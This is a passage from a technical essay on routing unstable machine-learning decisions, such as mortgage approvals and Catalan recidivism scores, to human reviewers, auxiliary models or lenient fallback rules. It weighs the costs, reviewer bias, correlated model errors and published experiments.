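A stable decision can still need a reviewer, who may notice that an applicant has just paid off the debts that led to her refusal. The hardest cases are the 600 unstable ones for which a reviewer is no better than the model. If the model decides them, the outcome may depend on a few labels, but human review costs money and produces slightly worse decisions. A lender might still prefer a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, but it should not claim that the review reduces errors.

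To measure the reviewers' advantage, the lender could randomly assign unstable cases either to the model or to reviewers. It would need about 1,250 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 30% and 25%. It would probably need fewer if the model and the reviewers decided the same cases.

### Choosing among several reviewers

Reviewers differ in skill and price. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) and related work extend learning to defer to several such experts, and the paper dates the first such extension of the earlier training losses to 2023. In the usual formulation, each expert has a cost per error and a fixed fee, and the system picks the one with the lowest expected total. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about an applicant, a junior underwriter 25% and a senior one 15%. A junior review costs $50 and a senior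 review $150. If an error costs $2,000, the expected totals are $600 for the model, $550 for the junior and $450 for the senior, so the case goes to the senior underwriter. If an error costs only $500, the totals are $150, $175 and $225, and the model should decide.

The standard methods for learning such a rule need every expert's decision on every training case. With three underwriters and 5,000 past cases, that is 15,000 decisions. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) consult at most one expert per case, choosing the cases on which the remaining candidate rules disagree most. Their method matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40% of the expert queries, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviews after training. It also assumes that the correct answer to each training case is known, which is in doubt when labels may be wrong.

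A system can also choose what evidence the decision-maker gets. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) illustrates this with a bank that checks transactions for fraud. The bank can buy the account's recent history or a report on the device used, and each is more useful to a different expert. These experts are models, but the same reasoning applies to people. For some applicants, giving a junior underwriter a $20 document might improve the decision more than passing the file to a senior underwriter.

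### When the reviewers made the labels

All of these comparisons require correct answers, but a mortgage lender often has only its own underwriters' past decisions. If those underwriters, or colleagues with the same training, review the unstable cases, they may repeat the mistakes that made the labels suspect.

How serious this is depends on where the wrong labels came from. Human review works well if a clerk entered an approval as a denial, because the original judgement was sound and a reviewer who reads the new applicant's file has no reason to repeat the clerk's mistake.

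If underwriters simply vary in their judgement, a second opinion is about as unreliable as the first, but several opinions together are better. Suppose that reviewers are each wrong in 25% of cases, independently of one another. A majority of three is then wrong in

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

of cases. The third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, so 1,000 cases take about 2,375 reviews. Errors fall from the model's 300 to 156, which is one error prevented for every 17 reviews. That is slightly better value than the single reviewer in the earlier example.

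Adding reviewers does not correct a bias they all share. If a lender's underwriters have wrongly refused many self-employed applicants, three of them may wrongly refuse the next one too, and their agreement would make the decision look thoroughly checked.

The usual way of measuring reviewers would not reveal this. If 100 self-employed applicants all deserved a loan but past underwriters refused 20 of them, a reviewer with the same bias would refuse the same 20. Her decisions would match every label, although a fifth of them would be wrong. A second reviewer who approved all 100 would be right every time, but his decisions would match only 80 labels. A system that learns to defer from these labels would rate him as the worse reviewer and send the cases to her.

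Even a few wrong labels can distort a comparison between a reviewer and a model. Suppose that, on the unstable cases, 5% of the labels are wrong and the reviewer is wrong 25% of the time. If she makes every mistake that the labels contain, she will disagree with the labels in 20% of cases. If she makes none of the same mistakes, she will disagree in 30%. A model with a true error rate of 30% will disagree with the labels in 25% to 35% of cases. The measured rates could therefore favour either one, even though the reviewer is more accurate.

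Madras and colleagues simulated a biased reviewer by training a model to have very different error rates for Black defendants and others. Their system partly compensated by deferring at different rates for the two groups. But it could do so because the COMPAS labels record whether people reoffended, so the reviewer's decisions could be compared with labels the reviewer had not produced.

A lender can similarly check its reviewers' decisions against repayment records, but only for applicants it approved. To learn about the others, it could approve a small random share of the unstable applications that its reviewers would refuse and see how many borrowers repay. It could also have underwriters from outside the firm judge a sample of files without seeing the earlier decisions, or give its reviewers pairs of test files that differ only in the applicant's employment or sex. Each of these checks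 costs money, but without any of them, the lender can say only that its reviewers are consistent with past practice, not that they are accurate.

### How people handle biased advice and deferred cases

An experiment with professionals suggests that reviewers often fail to correct a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system, which was designed to be fair for some participants and was discriminatory for others. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. If they had noticed the discrimination and wanted to stop it, they would probably have followed the biased advice less often. However, the participants saw advice on every case, whereas a deferring system passes on only selected cases and may give no advice.

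Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied cases deferred by a model that sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras into those with an animal and those without. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred photographs in random order. Depending on the photograph, participants saw the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half.

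| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.) Telling people that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and looked more closely. Bondi and colleagues didn't measure how long people looked, so this explanation is a guess. Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate.

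Showing the prediction did harm because people had difficulty with the same photographs that the model got wrong. Without seeing a prediction, participants correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than guessing. Seeing the wrong prediction alone lowered their accuracy on the misclassified photographs to 41.9%. Correct predictions helped less, because most people already agreed with them.

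These figures imply a very small benefit from deferral. In normal use, the model was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred. At the accuracies above, participants reviewing all of those photographs would have been right on roughly 60%. Yet volunteers who had earlier labeled the whole collection were individually right on about 96% of photographs. A reviewer's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor predictor of her accuracy on cases that are hard for a model. Loan officers have more training than the participants did, and two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew that the model had deferred. But two people are too few to establish how experts behave.

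Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a milder conclusion about showing people the model's prediction. In their 2024 online experiment, people judged whether statements were true, sometimes with the help of a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model. The researchers measured people's accuracy at each probability shown. When the model was confident, people who saw its probability were less accurate than the model alone, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When it was unsure, they were more accurate than the model. The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and send the rest to people.

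Showing people the model's probability on those remaining cases made almost no difference. The wildlife result may have been different because people can see that the model is uncertain from a probability near 50%, but not from "no animal present". The researchers then tested five policies in a second experiment. Each policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of what they had predicted, so their method seems reliable for this task.

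The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. So the benefit of human review can nearly disappear as models improve, at least for checking facts. In lending, reviewers may keep an advantage for longer if they can get information that the model never receives.

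Bondi and colleagues describe a somewhat more encouraging 2020 field study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in which staff screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The score influenced the staff, but they recognized its mistakes in many cases. Bondi and colleagues also describe a study in which clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when they received incorrect advice. Neither study looked at cases that a model had declined to decide.

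### Making review more than a formality

A reviewer needs evidence that the model didn't have. If she sees only the same income, debts and credit history, she is predicting the same thing from the same data, and the wildlife experiment suggests that she will struggle with the same cases. A lender can ask the applicant for a recent bank statement or an explanation of an old default, or let the reviewer call the applicant. In the invented example above, the whole benefit of review came from files with a letter the model couldn't use. The lender should probably check what a reviewer can add before it sets up a queue of cases for her.

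Extra evidence is useful only if the reviewer has time to read it. A reviewer who handles ten cases in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. If the lender doubles the referrals without hiring anyone, she has 24 minutes, and she may skip the documents that made her better than the model. Singh and colleagues warn that many deferred cases can also tire reviewers and raise their error rate, although they hold that rate constant in their calculations.

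The reviewer also needs the authority to override the model, which some legal standards for human involvement require. Gaudeul and colleagues found in interviews that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and recommended clear guidance on when to override a model's output. If a loan officer has to justify every override in writing but can accept the model's answer with one click, she will probably override too rarely.

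A high override rate doesn't prove that review is useful either. Suppose reviewers see the model's decisions on 1,000 unstable cases, of which 300 are wrong, and override 10% of them regardless of whether they are right. They correct 30 errors and create 70, so the total rises to 340. When the model is wrong in 30% of cases, reviewers improve on it only if they override wrong decisions more than 2⅓ times as often as right ones. A lender can measure both override rates using test files with known answers.

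The experiments support telling reviewers that the model has deferred. The evidence on also showing them its decision is mixed, with some harm in one experiment and hardly any effect in the other. For an unstable case, hiding the decision at first seems safer, because a few training labels could have reversed it and the reviewer may give it too much weight. The lender can ask her to record her own judgement before showing her the model's. Agarwal and colleagues found that combining people's separate judgements with the model's would add little accuracy once the confident cases were automated. But recording judgements first also lets the lender see how often reviewers disagree with the model and which of them change their minds after seeing its decision.

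### When referrals exceed capacity

Deferral works over the long run only if reviewers can finish cases faster than new ones arrive. In Meyer and colleagues' data, 38.7% of cases were unstable when 1% of the labels could be wrong. A lender that receives 200 mortgage applications a day and defers the same share has about 77 to review. If each reviewer handles ten a day, the lender needs at least eight reviewers. With seven, the backlog grows by about 7.4 cases a day and reaches roughly 370 after 50 working days.

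A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many cases will need human review, which depends on how well the system's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct answers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and calculated how many audits a clinician would have to review to reach 76% reliability. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%.

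If there are too few reviewers, the lender has to choose which deferred cases to send them. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the most accurate policy is to send people the cases on which their advantage over the model is largest. Suppose the model has a 45% chance of being wrong about one applicant and a reviewer has a 44% chance. For another applicant, the chances are 30% and 10%. The second case should go first, even though the model is more confident about it.

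Wu and colleagues also give a simple way to keep referrals near a target rate. The system keeps a counter for the reviewers and subtracts a multiple of it from their expected accuracy before choosing who decides. If reviewers should get 10% of cases, each referral raises the counter by 0.9, and each case that goes to the model lowers it by 0.1, but never below zero. After a run of referrals, only cases with a large expected benefit go to a person.

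This keeps the average workload on target but doesn't account for how long people are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the queue in the cost of each deferral. Suppose that an error costs $2,000, a review costs $100, each hour of waiting costs $10, and reviewers finish one case an hour. If no further cases arrive, deferring a case when b others are waiting costs 100 + 10b dollars. If more cases do arrive, the deferral costs more because it makes them wait longer too.

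| Cases waiting | Cost of deferring | Defer if the model's chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 5% |
| 30 | $400 | 20% |
| 60 | $700 | 35% |
| 90 | $1,000 | 50% |

With 90 cases waiting, the rule defers nothing, because a model with accurate probabilities is never more than 50% likely to be wrong about a yes-or-no question. These thresholds also allow too many deferrals, because Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right.

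A system that learns its thresholds from reviews has another difficulty, because it can check the model's answers only in the cases it defers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes the same problem for social-media posts. If the first five reviews at some confidence level all confirm the model's answer, a naive system might treat the model as always right at that level, stop deferring such cases and never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues' method instead uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. In a planned run of 50,000 cases, that is only 7% after five confirmations out of five, 77% after 50 out of 50 and 97% after 500 out of 500. This caution is sensible, but it uses up reviewers' time early on. The method has a further weakness for a lender, because any bias the reviewers share will pass from their answers into the thresholds.

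Human reviewers must also check some of the cases that the model decides itself, to make sure its error rate remains acceptable. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that controlling the error rate of automated answers requires a minimum amount of human evaluation. In the simplest version of such a check, a lender must review at least 59 randomly chosen automated decisions and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes at least 299 reviews, again with no errors found.

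If the queue is full, the method of Saketos and colleagues gives the model's answer. This is a reasonable way to keep costs down, but it leaves the model to decide an unstable case, where a few training labels could reverse the decision. Two applicants with identical files could then get different treatment because one applied on a busy day. Keeping both in the queue treats them alike but makes them wait, and a home buyer who waits too long can lose the house.

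A lender that knows its review capacity in advance can plan around it instead. If its reviewers can handle about 2,000 of every 10,000 applications, it can protect against errors in about 0.5% of the labels, based on the mortgage figures in the previous section. It can accept that level of protection, hire more reviewers or make the model more stable, but it shouldn't promise robustness to errors in 1% of the labels and then quietly let the model decide the cases reviewers don't reach.

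## Sending unstable cases to an auxiliary model

An auxiliary model can decide a deferred case in seconds, often for less than a cent. But if it was trained on the same labels as the first model, the same few mislabeled records may be able to reverse both models' decisions, in which case deferring the case doesn't help.

### Four kinds of auxiliary model

The simplest auxiliary model learns from the same labels by a method less sensitive to individual labels, such as a linear model with a stronger penalty or a vote among models trained on separate partitions of the data. This helps when the first model's decision depends on a few unusual records, but it can't correct an error shared by many records, because those will still outweigh the correct ones.

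A steadier model may be more useful as a replacement than as an auxiliary. With 1% of the labels in doubt, using the more heavily penalized income model described earlier for every case avoids more than 900 reviews per 10,000 cases. A lender that did this would also have only one model to explain.

The second kind of auxiliary model learns from different labels. A lender could check 5,000 old records against the original loan files and train a model on those alone. Checking against the files removes clerical errors but not bias. The lender could instead use another lender's records, which come from different clerks and underwriters, but those people may share the same prejudices. A smaller dataset also tends to produce a less accurate model, and the dataset may contain hardly anyone who resembles the applicant.

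A third option is to give the auxiliary model extra features, such as a year of bank transactions. Two applicants whose original features are identical may differ a lot in the new ones. If the lender trains the auxiliary model on the old labels, errors in those labels still affect it. If the lender already has the extra data for everyone, it should put them in the first model. An auxiliary model makes sense when the data are too expensive to collect for every applicant.

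Finally, the lender could describe the application in words to a general language model that was not trained on the lender's records. Flipping labels in those records can't change the model's answer, but the same is true of a classifier that rejects every application, so the lender has to judge the language model by its accuracy. The lender can also easily lose this independence by trying several prompts and keeping the one that best matches its own records, because the doubtful labels then influence the decision. Public mortgage data may also have been part of the model's training text.

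### When the same errors move both models

Suppose a lender tests its first model and a possible auxiliary model on 1,000 applicants whose correct outcomes it knows. Twenty of them are farmers. The training data contain only three farmers, all labeled "denied", although the lender had approved two. Both models have learned to refuse farmers. Half of the 20 new farmers deserve a loan, so both models are wrong about the same ten people. Among the other 980 applicants, each model is wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the other.

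| Applicants | First model wrong | Auxiliary model wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 farmers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 980 others | 196 | 196 | 39 | 39 |
| All 1,000 | 206 | 206 | 49 | 42 |

Across all applicants, the two models' errors look almost independent. Both models are wrong in 49 cases, when 42 would be expected if the errors were independent, and chance could easily produce that difference. But if k is 2 and the other decisions are robust, the lender defers only the 20 farmers, and correcting the same two labels would reverse both models' decisions on all of them. The auxiliary model refuses every farmer, as the lender's own model did, and the lender may mistake this agreement for confirmation.

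The lender therefore has to check the auxiliary model on the deferred cases. If that model learned from the same labels, the lender needs a certificate for the model's decision on each case. A certificate for k flips is enough even if the two models depend on exactly the same records, because no k wrong labels could have changed the auxiliary model's decision. In the example, the auxiliary model fails this check for every farmer. The methods of Mohgaonkar and colleagues can provide a certificate for each case when the auxiliary model is a vote among partitions.

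### Labels can also change which model decides

An applicant's outcome can depend on one label even when the auxiliary model's decision has a certificate. Suppose k is 1 and the first model follows the majority of the five most similar past applications, of which three were refused and two approved. It would refuse the applicant, but one flip could reverse that, so the lender defers her case to the auxiliary model, which approves her with a certificate for one flip. If the lender had recorded one of the two approvals as a refusal, the vote would have been 4–1 for refusal. One flip could not reverse that, so the first model would have kept the case and refused her.

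This cannot happen if the two models agree. Suppose that up to k labels change and the first model now keeps the case. Its new decision must withstand any k flips, including those that restore the original labels, so it must match its original decision. The auxiliary model's decision hasn't changed either, because it has a certificate for k flips. The applicant therefore gets the same answer whichever model decides, and k wrong labels can at most send her case to a reviewer.

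A lender can therefore let the auxiliary model settle a case only if the auxiliary model's decision has a certificate for k flips and matches the first model's. This reduces the number of reviews but doesn't make decisions more accurate, because the auxiliary model never corrects the first model's mistakes. If the lender lets it overrule the first model, accuracy may improve, but a few labels can again determine some outcomes by changing which model decides.

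### Cascades and two-stage deferral

Developers already pass cases between models, mostly to save money. In a model cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes its low-confidence cases to a more expensive one. In two-stage deferral, which is more general, the developer keeps the models fixed and trains a router to choose who decides each case.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, describe a simple way to train a router that chooses between two models. Each training case gets a target of +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The router learns to predict the average target for similar cases. If only the first model is right for 10% of similar cases and only the second for 25%, the average is −0.15, so passing the case to the second model is worthwhile if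 the penalty for using it is less than 0.15 of an error.

Errors in the router's own labels can make these targets wrong. Suppose the auxiliary model learned from audited records and correctly approves an applicant who is wrongly labeled "denied". If the first model denies the applicant, the target is +1, and the router learns not to send such cases to the auxiliary model. A lender with a limited budget for audits should probably check the router's training data first.

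Soen and colleagues tested several routers on models trained with wrong labels. In one experiment, they randomly relabeled the training images of ten of the 100 classes and trained two image classifiers on the corrupted data. The router's training data and the test images kept their original labels. The accuracies below are derived from the paper's results for routing at random.

| Training labels | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone |
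|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.2% | 69.4% |
| Ten classes relabeled | 57.2% | 59.8% |

The larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one, so its advantage shrank from 4.2 to 2.6 percentage points. A router trained on the targets above sent half of the images to the larger model and reached 61.2% accuracy. That is better than either model alone but far below even the smaller model's accuracy with clean labels. Presumably neither model had learned much about the ten relabeled classes, so passing those images from one to the other couldn't help. A lender would probably do worse with a similar setup, because it would rarely have clean labels for its router.

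Another of their experiments weakened only the second model, by giving it too little data instead of wrong labels. It was trained on every available photograph of a dog but only 4% of the other photographs. The first model was right on 67.6% of the test images and the second on 43.1%. When the routers had to send a quarter of the images to the second model, the best router reached 66.5% accuracy, which was worse than using the first model alone. Sending the images on which the first model was least confident gave 63.7%. The rule based on flip radii also risks lowering accuracy, because it chooses which cases to send without comparing the two models.

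The available decision-makers can also change, for example when a reviewer is on leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router that keeps learning during use. The router receives feedback only on whether the decision-maker it chose was right, so it sometimes has to try options that look worse. If it explores in 4% of cases by picking at random among approving, refusing, using the auxiliary model and asking a reviewer, it will refuse about 1% of applicants at random. A lender could hardly defend that, so it would be more reasonable to explore only between the auxiliary model and the reviewer.

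### How often models make the same mistakes

Choosing a model from another company doesn't ensure that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even between companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

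When two models are both wrong about a yes-or-no decision, they give the same answer, so the important measure is how often they are wrong about the same person. A hiring test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

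The researchers then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the overlap in rejections is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But the overlap also means that a second model will often reject the people the first one rejected.

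Newer models show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two kinds of model that grade texts against written criteria. Decision models output only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, while language models can reason before answering. Despite this difference, the two kinds often made the same mistakes. When language models judged the cases that one decision model had got wrong with the most confidence, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

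As a result, combining the models improved accuracy very little. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade from a decision model to one of the cheaper language models beat the best single model by more than 2.7 percentage points. With more expensive language models as the second stage, the largest gain was 1.7 points. These results come from grading texts, and some of the shared "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions that the human graders followed. A cascade based on confidence also wouldn't send the first model's most confident errors to the second model, while the rule based on flip radii might.

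Some of the theory of deferral assumes that this problem doesn't arise. DeSalvo and colleagues prove limits on how many expert answers their training method needs, but the proof assumes that for every case, at least one available expert is right. They suggest meeting this condition by adding a sufficiently diverse set of experts, but adding more models may not be enough if models tend to fail on the same cases.

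### Language models and records about people

There is little direct evidence on how well a language model could decide deferred loan applications. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared three small language models from 2024 with LightGBM, which builds boosted decision trees, at predicting loan repayment from tabular records. It measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, while the language models, which saw no labeled examples, had between 0.61 and 0.67.

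Combining LightGBM with the best language model gave 0.70, which is worse than LightGBM alone. Current language models are much more capable and may do better. Averages over all borrowers can't show whether a language model would help with the unstable cases.

A few labeled examples can improve a language model's predictions, but they also make it depend on labels again. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) tested models on the records of 30 patients, half of whom had heart disease. Without examples, Google's Gemini was right about 18 patients, and the reported rates imply that it classified 25 of the 30 as ill. With 15 labeled examples, it was right about 24 but missed five of the 15 ill patients, up from one. Thirty patients are too few for firm conclusions. Still, 15 labels are easy to check by hand, so a lender could use examples this way without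 relying on doubtful records.

### Reviewer or auxiliary model?

None of the cascade and deferral experiments described above used a label-flip certificate to choose which cases to send to an auxiliary model, so the comparison below relies on indirect evidence and on reasoning from how each option works.

| | Human reviewer | Auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | May struggle with the same cases, but can seek new evidence | May repeat the first model's mistakes |
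| Independence from the suspect labels | Unaffected by clerical errors, but may share the bias behind the labels | Ranges from none to complete, depending on the training data |
| Cost | High for every case | Low per case, plus the cost of any new data or audit |
| Delay | Depends on the queue | Seconds, once the data are available |
| Accountability | A named person can explain and reconsider the decision | The lender is still responsible, but nobody has looked at the case |

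Sending a case to an auxiliary model costs far less than a review. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main test, the most expensive language model made about 5,000 judgements for roughly $20, or 0.4 cents each. A mortgage file is longer than most of those texts, but even at 100 times the price, a decision would cost about 40 cents, compared with $100 for a review in the earlier examples.

A human reviewer is easier to hold accountable than an auxiliary model. An applicant can ask a reviewer to look at a document again or explain what would have changed the decision. If an auxiliary model decides, someone at the lender has to work out how two models and a routing rule produced the outcome. Passing the case to a second model also doesn't satisfy a law or lender policy that requires a person to be involved.

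A lender can compare the accuracy of reviewers and the auxiliary model on its own applicants by having both decide the same deferred cases separately. Only the cases that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. Suppose that in 400 cases with known correct outcomes, only the reviewer is right in 60 and only the model is right in 40. If the two were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about √100, or 10, so a difference of 20 is fairly strong evidence that the reviewer is more accurate. At $100 each, the reviews would cost $40,000, which is nearly the whole cost of the test.

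### A chain that ends with a person

A lender can let the first model decide the stable cases, send the unstable ones to the auxiliary model, and send reviewers only those that fail the auxiliary model's own test. The lender in the earlier example has about 77 unstable applications a day and needs eight reviewers. If the auxiliary model decides 40% of these applications, about 46 remain, and five reviewers are enough.

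Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a chain of this shape with a small language model, a larger one and a human expert. They choose the thresholds for passing cases on to minimize

risk = Pr(error without abstention) + λ_c · expected computing cost + λ_a · Pr(abstention),

where abstention means passing the case to the expert. On three of four sets of science and medical questions, the chain accumulated less risk than either model used alone with the option of abstaining. On the fourth, a set of US medical exam questions, the gain was unclear, probably because the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

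The formula does not account for the expert's mistakes. Fanconi and van der Schaar set λ_a, the penalty for passing a case to the expert, to a tenth of the penalty for an error. Ignoring computing costs, the chain should then pass a case on when the model's chance of error exceeds 10%. If the expert is wrong in 25% of such cases, the expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.25, so the threshold should be 35%. A lender that copied the original setting would send its expert reviewers many cases that the model would decide just as well.

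Reviewers' error rates may also rise when an auxiliary model settles some of their cases. Suppose reviewers would get 25% of 1,000 deferred cases wrong, but only 15% of the 400 that the auxiliary model settles. They would then get about 32% of the remaining 600 wrong. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) warns of this effect, which it calls "accuracy drag", although its own calculations assume the human is always right. In its experiments, placing a fast model before a slower reasoning model and a human reduced delay by up to 38% and cost by up to 46%.

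A developer can also add a statistical guarantee to a finished chain. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) does this for a chain of two language models and a human expert, without retraining. Such a guarantee relies on a calibration sample, so a lender could trust it only as much as the labels in that sample.

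## Settling unstable cases without a referral

A lender can also settle an unstable case without passing it to a reviewer or a second model. It can give the applicant the most favourable plausible decision, draw lots, take a vote among several models, or check the labels causing the instability and retrain. Deferral is worthwhile only if it does better than these alternatives.

### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

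Under the favourable-outcome rule, the lender approves an applicant if any plausible version of the labels would have led to an approval. For a linear model, that means approving her when

max z·y′ > 0,

where z holds the weights of the labels in her case and the maximum runs over every y′ in the plausible label set. The lender can find it with the ranking described earlier, this time flipping first the labels that raise her score most.

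Every refusal that remains is robust, so no one has been refused a loan because of label errors if the plausible label set contains the true labels. Approvals may still depend on label errors. As with deferral, changing one label can move a case across the threshold of k flips.

*Cross-model Fairness* (Sokol, Kull and colleagues, 2022) covers the same rule for models that are equally accurate but disagree about particular people. The researchers link the rule to the presumption of innocence, since someone whom an equally good model would clear has a reason to ask for that model. They tested it on models that users of OpenML, a public repository, had already built for three datasets. Giving each person the best result from any equally accurate model lowered accuracy by up to 15%. The exception was a German credit dataset in which 70% of people belong to the favourable class, where the rule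 improved models that were right less than 70% of the time.

The rule becomes more lenient as the set of alternatives grows. A very flexible type of model can fit the data equally well while favouring almost any chosen person, so Sokol and colleagues warn that everyone could receive the favourable outcome. They suggest restricting which models count. The same problem arises when the alternatives are sets of labels. When 6% of the mortgage labels could be wrong, no decision was robust, so the rule would approve every applicant.

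A single favourable prediction also outweighs all the unfavourable ones. If each new model independently has a 2% chance of producing a favourable prediction for a person, she has an 18% chance of a favourable result with ten models and a 79% chance with 78. A developer could make the rule more lenient just by training more models.

### The lowest-risk policy in Catalan prisons

The most detailed test of such a rule concerns RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate each prisoner's risk of reoffending. It uses 43 features and rates the risk as low, medium or high. Prison staff consider the rating in their evaluations, which inform parole decisions.

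The label records whether a person returned to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. Officials determine this by applying legal rules by hand, which is slow. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) turned the rules into a program and used it to label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison.

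Their models are scoring systems that add up whole-number points. They kept 78 whose training error was within one percentage point of the best they had found and whose error rates differed little between demographic groups. On average, two of these models chosen at random agreed on 91% of test cases. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of cases. On the rest, two models disagreed about 30% of the time, the rate a 64-to-14 split would produce.

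The models could have disagreed far more. Singh and Castillo prove that the average agreement in a large set of models with an average error rate L can be as low as about

1 − 2L(1 − L).

For models that are wrong in 35% of cases, roughly the rate in this test, the limit is about 54%. The 78 models agreed more often than that because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Most of the disputed cases were close to the line between high and low risk, although the models weighted the features quite differently.

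The lowest-risk policy gives each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models. The table compares it with RisCanvi, CatBoost (a type of boosted decision tree) and a single scoring system. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people who returned to prison and the accuracy on people who did not. The last two columns convert the published error rates into people per 1,000 releases.

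| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly rated high-risk | Missed returns to prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 37 | 244 |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 331 | 35 |
| Single scoring system | 64.6% | 70.0% | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest risk of 78 models | 71.2% | 70.6% | 197 | 90 |

The policy's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because rating everybody low-risk would have been right 71% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is about the same as CatBoost's. Compared with the single scoring system, the policy wrongly rates 108 fewer people as high-risk per 1,000 releases but misses 41 more who return to prison. That is an improvement only if a missed return is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong high-risk rating.

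Singh and Castillo also tried combining the models' predictions, picking a model at random for each person, and using the highest score. The lowest-risk policy had the best balanced accuracy of the four. They say this is partly because most people don't return to prison, so leniency is usually right. The other reason they give is that the training data lacked people released between 2015 and 2018 who stayed out of prison, because nobody could confirm that until five years after release.

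The second reason probably explains much of the result. The single scoring system wrongly rated 26.1% of non-returners as high-risk in the training data but 43.0% in the 2019 test. By then the models were rating too many people as high-risk, so almost any change that reduced that number would have helped. On the training data, the policy had a lower balanced accuracy than the single system (73.6% against 75.8%). Raising one model's threshold for "high risk" might have worked about as well, but that was not among the policies compared. The gap in the training data is likely to recur, though, because any prison service that retrains its model must wait five years to confirm who stayed out.

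All 78 models in the study learned from the same records with the same labels, so the 30% of cases on which they disagree doesn't measure how many decisions a few wrong labels could reverse. Even when every model rates a prisoner high-risk, that rating could still depend on a handful of labels.

### Why punishment differs from lending

The argument for leniency is based on the harm to prisoners when a tool overestimates their risk. Singh and Castillo appeal to *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They note that prisoners usually can't see how a model works, let alone find out that an equally good one would have rated them lower. The policy therefore acts as an automatic appeal. They acknowledge that it reduces public safety, but giving one prisoner a low rating doesn't stop another from getting one.

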